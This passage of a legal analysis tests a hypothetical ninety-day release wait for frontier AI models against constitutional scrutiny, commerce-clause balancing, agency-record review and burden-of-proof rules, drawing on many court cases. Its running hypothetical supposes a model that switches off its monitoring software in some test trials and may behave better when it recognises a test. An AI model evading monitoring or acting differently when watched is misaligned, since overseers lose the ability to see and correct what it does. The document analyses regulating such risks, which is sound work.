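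The law also had to avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary. TikTok proposed milder measures, including disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the government has latitude to choose among effective measures, and that this ban was conditional, since a sale would end it. The government had also spent two years negotiating a security agreement with ByteDance before deciding that it would not work. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately, explained why other options would fail. A warning to users, for example, would not protect the people in their contact lists.

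States have lost under this same test when they did not seriously try milder measures first. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept protesters 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, because the state had not seriously tried less restrictive measures that had worked elsewhere.

The justices decided *TikTok* a week after hearing argument and stressed that the ruling was narrow. They relied only on the public record and ignored the government's classified evidence. Justice Gorsuch approved, because a company cannot rebut evidence it has not seen. This could matter for AI because a regulator may have test results about biological weapons that it would rather not publish, and it cannot count on showing them to the judge alone.

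The ninety-day rule would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, but less easily than the TikTok law did. The state can prove what the model did in the test, but it must predict what the model would do in ordinary use. That prediction is the weakest part of its case, because it has nothing comparable to the long record of Chinese data collection that supported the TikTok law. Expert testimony can partly support the prediction, and even a few incidents from deployed models would support it more. The rule's burden resembles that of the conditional ban in *TikTok*, because the developer can end the wait in about six weeks by getting an evaluation. A judge would still want to know why the legislature chose 90 days, and whether it considered letting the developer release the model to a limited group of customers in the meantime.

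The state might also get less deference than Congress. In *Turner II*, the Court deferred to Congress because legislatures are better than judges at gathering large amounts of evidence and because the Court owes respect to Congress as an equal branch of government. Only the first reason clearly applies to a state legislature.

### Strict scrutiny and the video game studies

Strict scrutiny changes how courts treat disagreement among experts. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Strict scrutiny required the state to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was actually necessary to solve it. California relied largely on research by psychologist Craig Anderson, who had found links between violent games and aggression.

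Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion found three faults with this research. Nearly all of it showed only correlation, so aggressive children might simply prefer violent games. The effects were small, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. Anderson had also conceded that television violence had effects of about the same size, and that he had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. California did not plan to restrict those cartoons, which made the judges doubt that it was serious about the problem it described.

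California also cited *Turner* to argue that legislators may make a predictive judgment when studies conflict. The Court refused to extend that deference to strict scrutiny. Scalia wrote that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice", so the state loses if the evidence is divided.

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and attached a long list of studies on both sides. He said that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to decide which researchers were right, and he took this as a reason to defer to the legislature, especially since several associations of health professionals had found a significant risk. The majority considered the same conflicting research and ruled the other way, so the outcome depended less on the quality of the studies than on which side should lose when studies conflict.

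### Deference on security under a demanding test

A year before *Brown*, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court deferred much more to the federal government. A federal statute made it a crime to give training or expert advice to groups the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach one of these groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny, though it never called the test strict scrutiny.

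The government relied on a finding by Congress that any contribution to these groups facilitates their crimes, and on a sworn statement from a State Department official. It had no study showing that lessons in peaceful advocacy lead to violence. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the lessons could free up the groups' resources for attacks and lend them legitimacy that would help them recruit members and raise money. He wrote that the statute was preventive, and that in matters of security the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle".

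Breyer dissented here too, this time because the government had too little evidence. He saw no evidence that this kind of teaching would help anyone commit an attack, and he thought the legitimacy argument had no natural limit.

California had far more research in *Brown* than the government had in *Humanitarian Law Project*, yet California lost. The outcomes differed mostly because of the subject. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court thought that officials knew things about terrorist groups that judges could not easily find out, and that waiting for better proof would be dangerous. But the ruling covered only help given in coordination with a terrorist group, and left people free to say whatever they liked about the group on their own.

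### Disputed science in the Ohio social media case

The most useful recent case on disputed science is *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, which concerns an Ohio law requiring social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged the law, and a trial judge blocked it. In June 2026 a Sixth Circuit panel reversed that decision by two votes to one. Judges Clay, Batchelder and Ritz each wrote a separate opinion.

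Two of the judges, Eric Clay and Kevin Ritz, applied strict scrutiny because whether the law covers a site depends partly on the site's subject matter. Clay thought the law passed, and Ritz thought it failed. Alice Batchelder also voted for Ohio, but because NetChoice had attacked the law in all its applications without showing how many of them were unconstitutional. She doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test and did not decide whether the law would survive it. So a state that cites the case to show that the evidence satisfied strict scrutiny is relying on Clay's opinion, which no other judge joined.

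Ohio's main exhibit was a 2023 advisory on social media from the U.S. Surgeon General. One study it cited followed 6,595 American adolescents and found twice the risk of poor mental health among those who used social media for more than three hours a day. Another used Facebook's gradual spread across colleges and found that its arrival was associated with a 9% rise in depression and a 12% rise in anxiety. In a randomized trial, people who left a platform for four weeks reported greater well-being. But the advisory states that most of the research is correlational and concerns adults or young adults, and that the results vary. Both sides had agreed not to call expert witnesses, so nobody cross-examined a researcher about the research.

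Clay distinguished *Brown* because the Ohio law did not restrict what ideas children could see, and because the evidence linked social media to serious harms such as depression, whereas California had shown only small effects. He added that NetChoice had offered no evidence that other media harm children in the same way. That comment is hard to reconcile with strict scrutiny, which should require the state to show what is special about the thing it restricts.

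Clay also wrote that Ohio had produced enough evidence because the link between social media and children's well-being was "neither novel nor implausible". That language comes from *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), where the U.S. Supreme Court said that the evidence a legislature needs varies with the novelty and plausibility of its justification. The case was about limits on campaign contributions, which courts review under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny.

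Ritz accepted that social media can harm minors and that Ohio's evidence might be stronger than California's. He would have struck the law down even with better studies, because a parent consents once and the child can then use the site without supervision.

Critics focused on Clay's use of the evidence. Techdirt's *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling* (2026) criticizes him for relying on a report that, by its own account, has no causal evidence. That goes a little too far, since researchers use randomized trials and staggered rollouts to identify causes. But the trial and the Facebook study involved adults and college students, and Ohio's law covers children under 16. Reason's *6th Circuit Backs Ban on Ohio Minors Using Social Media Without Parental Permission* (2026) disputes Clay's view that the law raises no meaningful concern about silencing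 valuable speech. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, wants the U.S. Supreme Court to overturn the decision.

The justices may get the opportunity. On August 5, the full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case (MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026)). On August 17, the Sixth Circuit put the ruling on hold while NetChoice asks the Supreme Court for review (*NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026)). In late October, NetChoice was still preparing its petition (MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026)).

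On the same facts as before, the ninety-day rule would probably fail strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but experts disagree about whether the model could cause them, and under *Brown* the state bears the risk of that uncertainty. The state would do better to define the "actual problem" as the release of models that evade monitoring, because its evaluator has observed such evasion directly, but it would still have to connect that behavior to harm. It would also have to show that milder measures, such as a limited release under outside supervision, would not work.

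Clay's opinion would help the state less than the state might hope. He asked for less evidence because the harm was familiar, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model would be an extremely new kind of harm.

### Balancing burdens on interstate trade

The balancing test for state laws that burden interstate trade comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, although the company already had a packing plant 31 miles away in California. Complying would have cost about $200,000, and the benefit to Arizona was that the fruit would carry the state's name. The Court asked whether the burden was "clearly excessive" compared with the supposed local benefit, and ruled against Arizona.

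Safety is a weightier benefit than the melon labeling at issue in *Pike*, but judges sometimes check whether it is real. Iowa banned 65-foot double-trailer trucks from its highways, but a 14-day trial produced strong evidence that they were as safe as the shorter trucks the state allowed. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981). A state usually does better when its evidence is debatable. Minnesota's ban on plastic milk containers, for example, survived both *Pike* and rational basis review.

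The Court returned to the test in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures, and almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The producers argued that the law would force farmers across the country to rebuild their barns. They lost five to four, but the five justices in the majority did not agree on why. Three thought judges cannot weigh producers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Two of those three, together with the other two, thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The four dissenters thought the producers had alleged one and would have let the case continue.

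Six justices still accepted that judges can do this kind of weighing, so *Pike* remains good law. In practice, the challenger must first show a substantial burden on the interstate market, and losses to particular companies may not be enough. The court examines the state's benefits only after that showing.

The ninety-day rule would probably pass, because the $40 million loss falls on one company. The developer's better argument is that companies release a model everywhere at once, so one state's waiting period delays customers in the other 49. *Ross* weakens this argument, because the justices refused to treat a law as nearly always invalid merely for affecting how businesses operate elsewhere. The developer could also release the model in the other states first. If a dozen states adopted different tests and waiting periods, the burden would look much heavier, and the state would need to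 show that its rule made people safer than the other states' rules already did.

### Are security cases a sound guide for AI?

States and federal officials who defend AI restrictions will want to cite *TikTok* and *Humanitarian Law Project*, because the government won both cases with predictions. There is a reasonable case for letting them, since the harms are severe and may be irreversible, and a government that waits for proof may not get it until a disaster happens. Some of the feared harms, such as attacks with biological weapons, are security threats in the ordinary sense. Gorsuch acknowledged in *TikTok* that judging what an adversary will do involves "large elements of prophecy", but he still found the record compelling. The appeals court in that case had assumed that strict scrutiny, the hardest test, applied and still upheld the law, so evidence of this kind can sometimes meet it.

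One argument against giving state AI laws the same deference is that state legislatures lack the federal government's role in security. Judges defer on security partly because the Constitution gives foreign affairs and defense to Congress and the President. They also defer because the government has intelligence that judges lack, whereas the developer usually knows the most about a frontier model. The developer's knowledge does not always work in its favor, however. Batchelder noted scientists' complaint that social media companies had withheld the data needed to measure their effects, and a judge might be reluctant to let an AI company benefit from a gap in the evidence that it could have filled.

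Deference on security has also gone badly wrong. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court accepted the military's claim that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Four decades later a federal judge vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction, because the government had withheld reports that contradicted the claim.

The government sometimes loses even when it predicts grave harm. In 1971 it made that prediction about newspapers publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to stop them. Eight years later a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, reasoning that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could be irreversible. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Both cases involved prior restraints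 and are probably closer than *TikTok* to a ban on publishing model weights.

The most useful part of *TikTok* is how the government structured its proof. It documented the capability, the legal power and the motive, and asked the judges to accept a prediction only about what would follow. A state can argue the same way about a model and cite *Turner* for deference to its prediction. The extra deference given to security judgments is harder to justify outside federal measures against foreign governments, terrorists or weapons of mass destruction. A state defending the ninety-day rule should prepare its evidence assuming it will not receive that extra deference.

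## Building the record behind an agency rule

Statutes on frontier models will probably leave many details to agencies, such as where to set the capability threshold and which tests count. A developer who objects to those details may be able to challenge them without a constitutional claim, by arguing that the agency exceeded its authority under the statute or that the record does not support the rule.

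Suppose Congress tells a federal agency to regulate the release of frontier models that "may endanger public safety", and the agency proposes the ninety-day rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies operate, it must publish the proposal, invite comments, consider them and explain its final decision. (State agencies follow state statutes, which are often similar.)

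### Two tests for an agency's evidence

Courts review such a rule by default under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The leading U.S. Supreme Court case, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The federal highway safety agency repealed the requirement before it took effect because most manufacturers planned to install automatic belts that drivers could detach, and the agency doubted that these would do much good. The Court held the repeal unlawful because, as Pierce (2026) summarizes the ruling, the agency had ignored an alternative and made a finding that contradicted the evidence. The agency could have required airbags, which was the obvious alternative.

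Under *State Farm*, a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, overlooked an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to pass as expert judgment. Judges may not replace the agency's judgment with their own or uphold a rule for a reason the agency never gave, although the Supreme Court later upheld a statute in *Beach* for reasons Congress never gave. When the evidence is uncertain, the agency must explain why it made its choice despite the uncertainty, and merely pointing to the uncertainty is not enough.

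The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to repealing a safety standard as to adopting one, so a later administration would need its own record to repeal the ninety-day rule.

The other test is substantial-evidence review, in which a court considers the whole record and decides whether a reasonable mind might accept the evidence as adequate. An agency can pass even if the evidence also supports the opposite conclusion. This test applies to formal proceedings that resemble a trial, and to ordinary rules if Congress has written it into the statute, as it did for workplace safety and toxic chemicals.

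Judges disagree about how much the choice between substantial-evidence review and arbitrary-or-capricious review matters. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a case about an asbestos ban, the Fifth Circuit treated substantial-evidence review as more demanding. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, had written in 1984 that the two tests require the same factual support. Drafters of an AI statute should still choose deliberately, because a challenger may be able to sue in a court that considers substantial-evidence review stricter.

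### Lead in gasoline

The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) is the most helpful precedent for an agency that cannot prove harm. Congress had let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". About 90% of gasoline contained lead at the time. Everyone accepted that lead was toxic in high doses and that cars produced most of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm from cars.

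EPA published three successive reviews of the health evidence, including contrary studies, and took comments on two versions of the rule. It concluded that lead emissions posed "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and ordered refiners to reduce lead to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. The manufacturers argued that the statute required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. They persuaded the first panel of judges, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four.

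Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion treats danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm can be a danger, as can a larger chance of lesser harm. Wright relied on an earlier case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. The theory that swallowing the fibers causes cancer was unproven, but the judges in that case found it sufficient because cancer is so serious. Because the risk was remote, they gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping instead of ordering an immediate halt.

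*Ethyl* lets an agency draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections, but not from "hunches or wild guesses". Its reasoning also depends on the statute's wording. Wright contrasted "will endanger" with another section of the same act, which required an "adverse effect" and therefore actual harm.

An AI agency would like to cite *Ethyl*, but in that case EPA knew how lead harms people and was uncertain about the size of the effect from cars. With the ninety-day rule, experts also disagree about whether a model that switches off its monitoring in a test would ever do anything catastrophic.

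### The benzene limit

Four years later, in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lost in the U.S. Supreme Court because it had skipped a step that EPA had taken. OSHA had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The evidence that benzene causes leukemia came mostly from much higher exposures. OSHA relied on a general policy that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and that it should set the limit as low as industry could manage. It expected employers to spend $266 million on equipment and up to $205 million on first-year operating costs, to benefit about 35,000 workers.

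Justice John Paul Stevens's lead opinion held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor significant. Those odds differ by a factor of a million, and he left the agency to choose the threshold between them. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, so the numbers are guidance and not a binding rule.

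OSHA might have been able to make the finding. An industry witness had estimated that the existing limit would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk to each worker of

(2 ÷ 30,000) × (45 ÷ 6) = 1 in 2,000,

which is half of Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example. The witness meant this as an upper limit, but OSHA could at least have argued that it was significant. Instead it dismissed the estimate, said that it could not quantify the benefits precisely, and chose the most protective limit.

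The opinion gives agencies more latitude than its result suggests. Stevens wrote that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also keep monitoring workers whose exposure was below the limit to check its assumptions. An AI agency could do the same by requiring incident reports on models just below its threshold.

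### Nuclear waste and the frontiers of science

Government lawyers defending a technical rule nearly always quote the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. An appeals court found this arbitrary because the Commission admitted it was uncertain. The justices reversed unanimously. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be at its most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

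O'Connor gave two other reasons. The assumption had a limited purpose, since it did not select a waste site or a disposal method, and the Commission had offset it by assuming elsewhere that all the gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. The Commission had also explained how the assumption might be wrong. Water could enter the site through a geologic fault, after a meteor strike, or because someone dug into it, and the Commission's staff had modeled the consequences.

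In this case, the court deferred to an agency that assumed safety. An agency that decided frontier models need no waiting period could cite the case just as easily as one that required a waiting period.

Adler (2021) writes in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* that courts arguably defer most to agencies on scientific and highly technical questions within the agencies' expertise. A new AI office might struggle to show such expertise, especially if it depends on developers for most of its data. It would have a better claim if it ran some tests itself and published the qualifications of the people who ran them. If the developer also argues that the rule restricts speech, the court will apply a tier of constitutional scrutiny as well, and the agency cannot count on the same deference there.

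### The asbestos ban

A large record does not guarantee that a rule will survive in court. EPA spent ten years on its asbestos rule, and its panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, before the agency banned almost all products containing asbestos in 1989. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The statute required substantial evidence and the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, the Fifth Circuit sent the ban back to the agency.

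EPA's main fault was that it compared a ban only with having no new rules, and did not calculate how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. It also refused to assess the dangers of substitutes for asbestos, although some were known carcinogens. For some products, it estimated people's exposure by analogy with other products, a method it announced only after the hearings had ended.

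The judges also criticized EPA for counting only the lives it would save over the next thirteen years, then using the uncounted later lives to justify costs that looked very high. The ban on asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million. EPA could probably have made a stronger case for the ban by counting lives saved over a longer period, since asbestos diseases take decades to develop.

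According to Rothschild (2024), people long considered the chemicals statute ineffective after the asbestos ban failed. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 EPA issued a new rule on chrysotile, the type of asbestos still in use. The Fifth Circuit heard a challenge to that rule on June 1, 2026, and asked the parties to prove that they had standing (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case*, 2026). According to ADAO (2026), a campaign group and one of the petitioners, the government's lawyer told the judges that if EPA cannot ban asbestos, it is unclear when it could ever ban a chemical. The court was also considering EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride, and one judge had called those restrictions "very, very, very stringent" (Borst, *Judges grill Trump admin over 'blurry' defense of toxics rule*, 2025).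 Both cases were still undecided in mid-2026, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

The Fifth Circuit said that a total ban carries a heavier burden than a milder rule, which helps the ninety-day rule. An agency can also need evidence for a decision not to regulate. Beveridge & Diamond's review notes that the Ninth Circuit sent back another chemical rule because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated.

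### What Loper Bright and Seven County changed

For forty years, U.S. judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, but they do not have to accept it just because it is reasonable.

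After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "appropriate" limits, and the judge then checks whether the agency stayed within that discretion and reasoned properly. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must settle whether the agency had authority before they reach the *State Farm* question.

Courts would now give the agency no deference on several questions about the ninety-day rule, including whether a model can "endanger public safety" if the harm depends on a criminal misusing it, and whether a power to regulate release includes a power to require outside testing. A developer could also argue that Congress must speak clearly before an agency takes control of a major industry, a principle the Supreme Court has used against several ambitious rules. The agency should still get deference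 on whether 40 incidents in 1,000 trials indicate a danger, because that is a factual and predictive question.

Relying on *Ethyl* takes some care after *Loper Bright*, because the *Ethyl* court said it owed EPA's interpretation great deference. But Wright also concluded that the interpretation was correct, so his reasoning may survive. Agencies can still win under similar statutes. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's decision to list two "forever chemicals" as hazardous under a statute covering substances that "may present substantial danger" (Beveridge & Diamond, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous Substances*, 2026). The judges found that EPA had "adequately considered and reasonably explained" its decision (Mealey's, *D.C. Circuit Affirms EPA’s PFAS CERCLA Designation, Denies Industry Oppositions*, 2026).

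*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthened courts' deference to agencies on facts and predictions. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court wanted more analysis of the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges should accept an agency's choices about how widely and deeply to study a problem if they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. He also repeated the *Baltimore Gas* principle for predictive and scientific judgments.

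A developer would reply that the environmental statute in *Seven County* requires agencies only to study a project's effects and does not tell them what to decide. A court might therefore accept a gap in an environmental review that it would not accept in an agency's justification for restricting a business. The distinction is fair, but Kavanaugh described the deference as part of ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review.

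### Evidence in public comments on AI

Some of an agency's record comes from public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied what commenters cite when federal agencies ask about AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 proceedings at 10 agencies, including both proposed rules and requests for information. After removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, they had 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and compared types of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

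In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, made up 42% of the citations to research. All types of organizations commonly cited their own work, but 38 commenters accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

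Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy may be a delaying tactic, since the companies offer so little evidence themselves. The data cannot establish this, because citation counts are not evidence of motive and a company can describe its own test results without citing anything. The researchers also removed supplementary attachments and did not measure whether the citations influenced anyone.

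An agency building a record for a rule cannot expect developers to volunteer the evidence it needs, so its proposal should ask for specific information, such as the results of internal tests of whether models evade monitoring. If developers decline, the agency can say so in its explanation of the rule. Because the field moves so fast, the agency will also have to rely on preprints, and it should explain why it trusts the ones it uses.

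Tran and colleagues also describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their records easier to defend. The law encourages this, because an agency must respond to serious objections but does not have to accept them.

### Writing the record for the ninety-day rule

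The agency should begin with the statutory trigger and use the same words in its finding. If the statute says "may endanger public safety", the agency should find that certain models may endanger public safety, and explain what it takes each word to mean. It should not promise to prove more than the statute requires, because a challenger will hold it to that promise.

The agency should next document the risk. It should report the evaluator's result, a rate of 4% with a margin of error of about one percentage point, and make separate findings on ordinary use and on the harm that could follow. If it sets the threshold at 2%, it should explain why it did not choose 1% or 5%.

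Test results can be weaker evidence than they appear. In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a type of foam insulation that releases formaldehyde, relying on tests in homes and laboratories. The Fifth Circuit overturned the ban for lack of substantial evidence, as summarized in Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). Many of the homes tested belonged to people who had complained, and the cancer estimate depended on one experiment with about 240 rats. An AI agency would invite the same criticism if it tested a single model that had already caused alarm, so it should test several, including some that nobody suspects.

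The agency should then list its assumptions and publish them while people can still comment. For each assumption, the agency can say what evidence supports it and whether it probably overstates or understates the danger. Suppose the agency assumes that models behave in ordinary use as they do in tests. That could overstate the danger if customers add their own safeguards, or understate it if the models behaved better because they recognized the test.

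An agency that must keep some results secret should publish enough other evidence to justify the rule without them, or ask Congress for a procedure that lets judges consider them. In 2022 EPA ordered several companies to test an industrial solvent, and an industry group sued. The D.C. Circuit (2024) ruled for the group and refused to count the non-public part of EPA's record as substantial evidence under the chemicals statute. A duty to test resembles the ninety-day rule more closely than an asbestos ban does.

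The agency should answer contrary evidence directly. If the developer's experts think a serious attack is very unlikely, for example, the agency should set out their best argument and say where it disagrees. It may be able to accept their estimate and still justify the rule, as OSHA perhaps could have done with the industry's figure of two deaths.

The last step is to compare lighter options. These include incident reporting alone, a limited release to selected customers, and a shorter wait. For each, the agency should estimate how much danger would remain and what the option would cost. If the developer's losses accrue evenly and it gets an evaluation in six weeks, the delay costs

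$40 million × (42 ÷ 90) ≈ $19 million,

plus the evaluator's fee. That figure holds only if evaluators are available, so the agency should check how many there are and how long developers would have to queue. It should also consider what customers would use during the wait. If many would switch to a foreign model with weaker safeguards, the rule could increase the danger, much as a substitute for asbestos might itself cause cancer.

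### How the failures appear in court opinions

Judges tend to describe the same few failures in similar language, so a drafter can check a record against it before publishing the rule.

| Failure | Wording to expect | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The agency never makes the finding that the statute requires | The official "exceeded his power" | Benzene |
| It ignores an obvious alternative | It "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem" | *State Farm* |
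| It moves straight to the harshest option | It cannot "simply skip several rungs" | *Corrosion Proof Fittings* |
| It reveals its method too late for comment | It held "critical analysis in reserve" | *Corrosion Proof Fittings* |
| It uses benefits it never counted to justify any cost | Those benefits are not a "trump card" | *Corrosion Proof Fittings* |
| Its lawyers supply the reasons in court | "Post hoc rationalizations" | *State Farm* |

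A court that finds one of these failures usually sends the rule back, and often cancels it in the meantime. The agency can repair its explanation and try again, but 33 years passed between the failure of the asbestos ban and EPA's new rule. An AI agency would have much less time, because a threshold designed for one generation of models may not suit the next. It can limit the damage from a loss in court by justifying the testing requirement and the waiting period separately, and by stating in the rule that either can remain in force without the other.

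## Deciding whether developers or regulators carry the burden

Even a careful record has gaps, and the burden of proof determines who loses because of them. In American agency proceedings that resemble a trial, whoever proposes a rule or order carries the burden unless a statute assigns it differently. In the Benzene case, OSHA's policy on carcinogens conflicted with this principle because it would have shifted the burden to industry without authority from Congress. A legislature that wants AI developers to carry the burden should therefore assign it to them in the statute.

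### One test result under four rules

Under a stricter version of the ninety-day rule, an official could extend the wait for any model that switches off its monitoring software in more than 2% of trials. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 trials and the model does this in four of them. That is exactly 2%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. After hearing both sides' experts, the official still can't tell whether the true rate is above the limit.

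| What the statute provides | Result |
|---|---|
| The state must prove that the rate is above 2% | The developer may release the model |
| The developer must prove that the rate is 2% or lower | The wait continues |
| The law presumes that large models exceed 2% until the developer proves otherwise | The wait continues |
| The law presumes that large models exceed 2% until the developer produces some contrary evidence | The developer may release the model |

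A presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from some other fact, here the model's size, unless someone rebuts it. The last two rows differ only in how much it takes to rebut the presumption. In civil trials in U.S. federal courts, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production. Once the developer presents an expert who puts the true rate at 1%, the state has to persuade the factfinder without relying on the presumption. A drafter who writes only "presumed" may therefore get much less than intended. Presumptions can also favor the developer. For example, the law could treat a model that passed a standard test as safe until the regulator gives a reason for doubt.

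Who carries the burden matters less when the evidence favors one side. If the official thinks it 60% likely that the model is within the limit, the developer wins on a preponderance of the evidence no matter who carries the burden. If the developer must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, it loses, because that standard requires a firm belief and 60% falls short of one. Requiring developers to prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt would probably amount to a ban.

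### Drugs, aircraft and chemicals

A 1938 law required American drug makers to submit safety tests but let them start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling its distributor that the application was incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required manufacturers to show, with well-controlled studies, that their drugs work. A drug now stays off the market unless the FDA approves it. The FDA still approves cancer treatments with severe side effects when the benefits outweigh them.

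An aircraft manufacturer must likewise show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets the safety rules. FAA guidance allows a probability of roughly one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would cause a crash. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts they understand. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a software standard, DO-178C, under which companies document their work throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. AI developers could easily keep similar records, but they would find it harder to calculate a failure probability because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates.

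Aviation also shows how putting the burden on developers can fail. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA.

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, assigns the burden of proof according to how dangerous a substance is. Under its "no data, no market" principle, anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data. For listed substances of very high concern, a company must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Regulators who want to restrict other substances must themselves show that the risk is unacceptable.

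The United States did nearly the reverse until 2016. A company gave the EPA 90 days' notice of a new chemical and could then sell it if the agency took no action. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices contained health or safety test data. The EPA generally could not order tests without evidence that a chemical might be dangerous, and that evidence was hard to get without tests. By 2005 the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when the program began. Since 2016 the EPA has had to make a finding about each new chemical before anyone may sell it.

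### The EU AI Act's presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Article 51(2)), and classifies such a model as posing "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks (Article 52(1)) and may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception (Article 52(2)). The Commission must reject arguments that fall short of that standard (Article 52(3)). Classification doesn't stop a release, but the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

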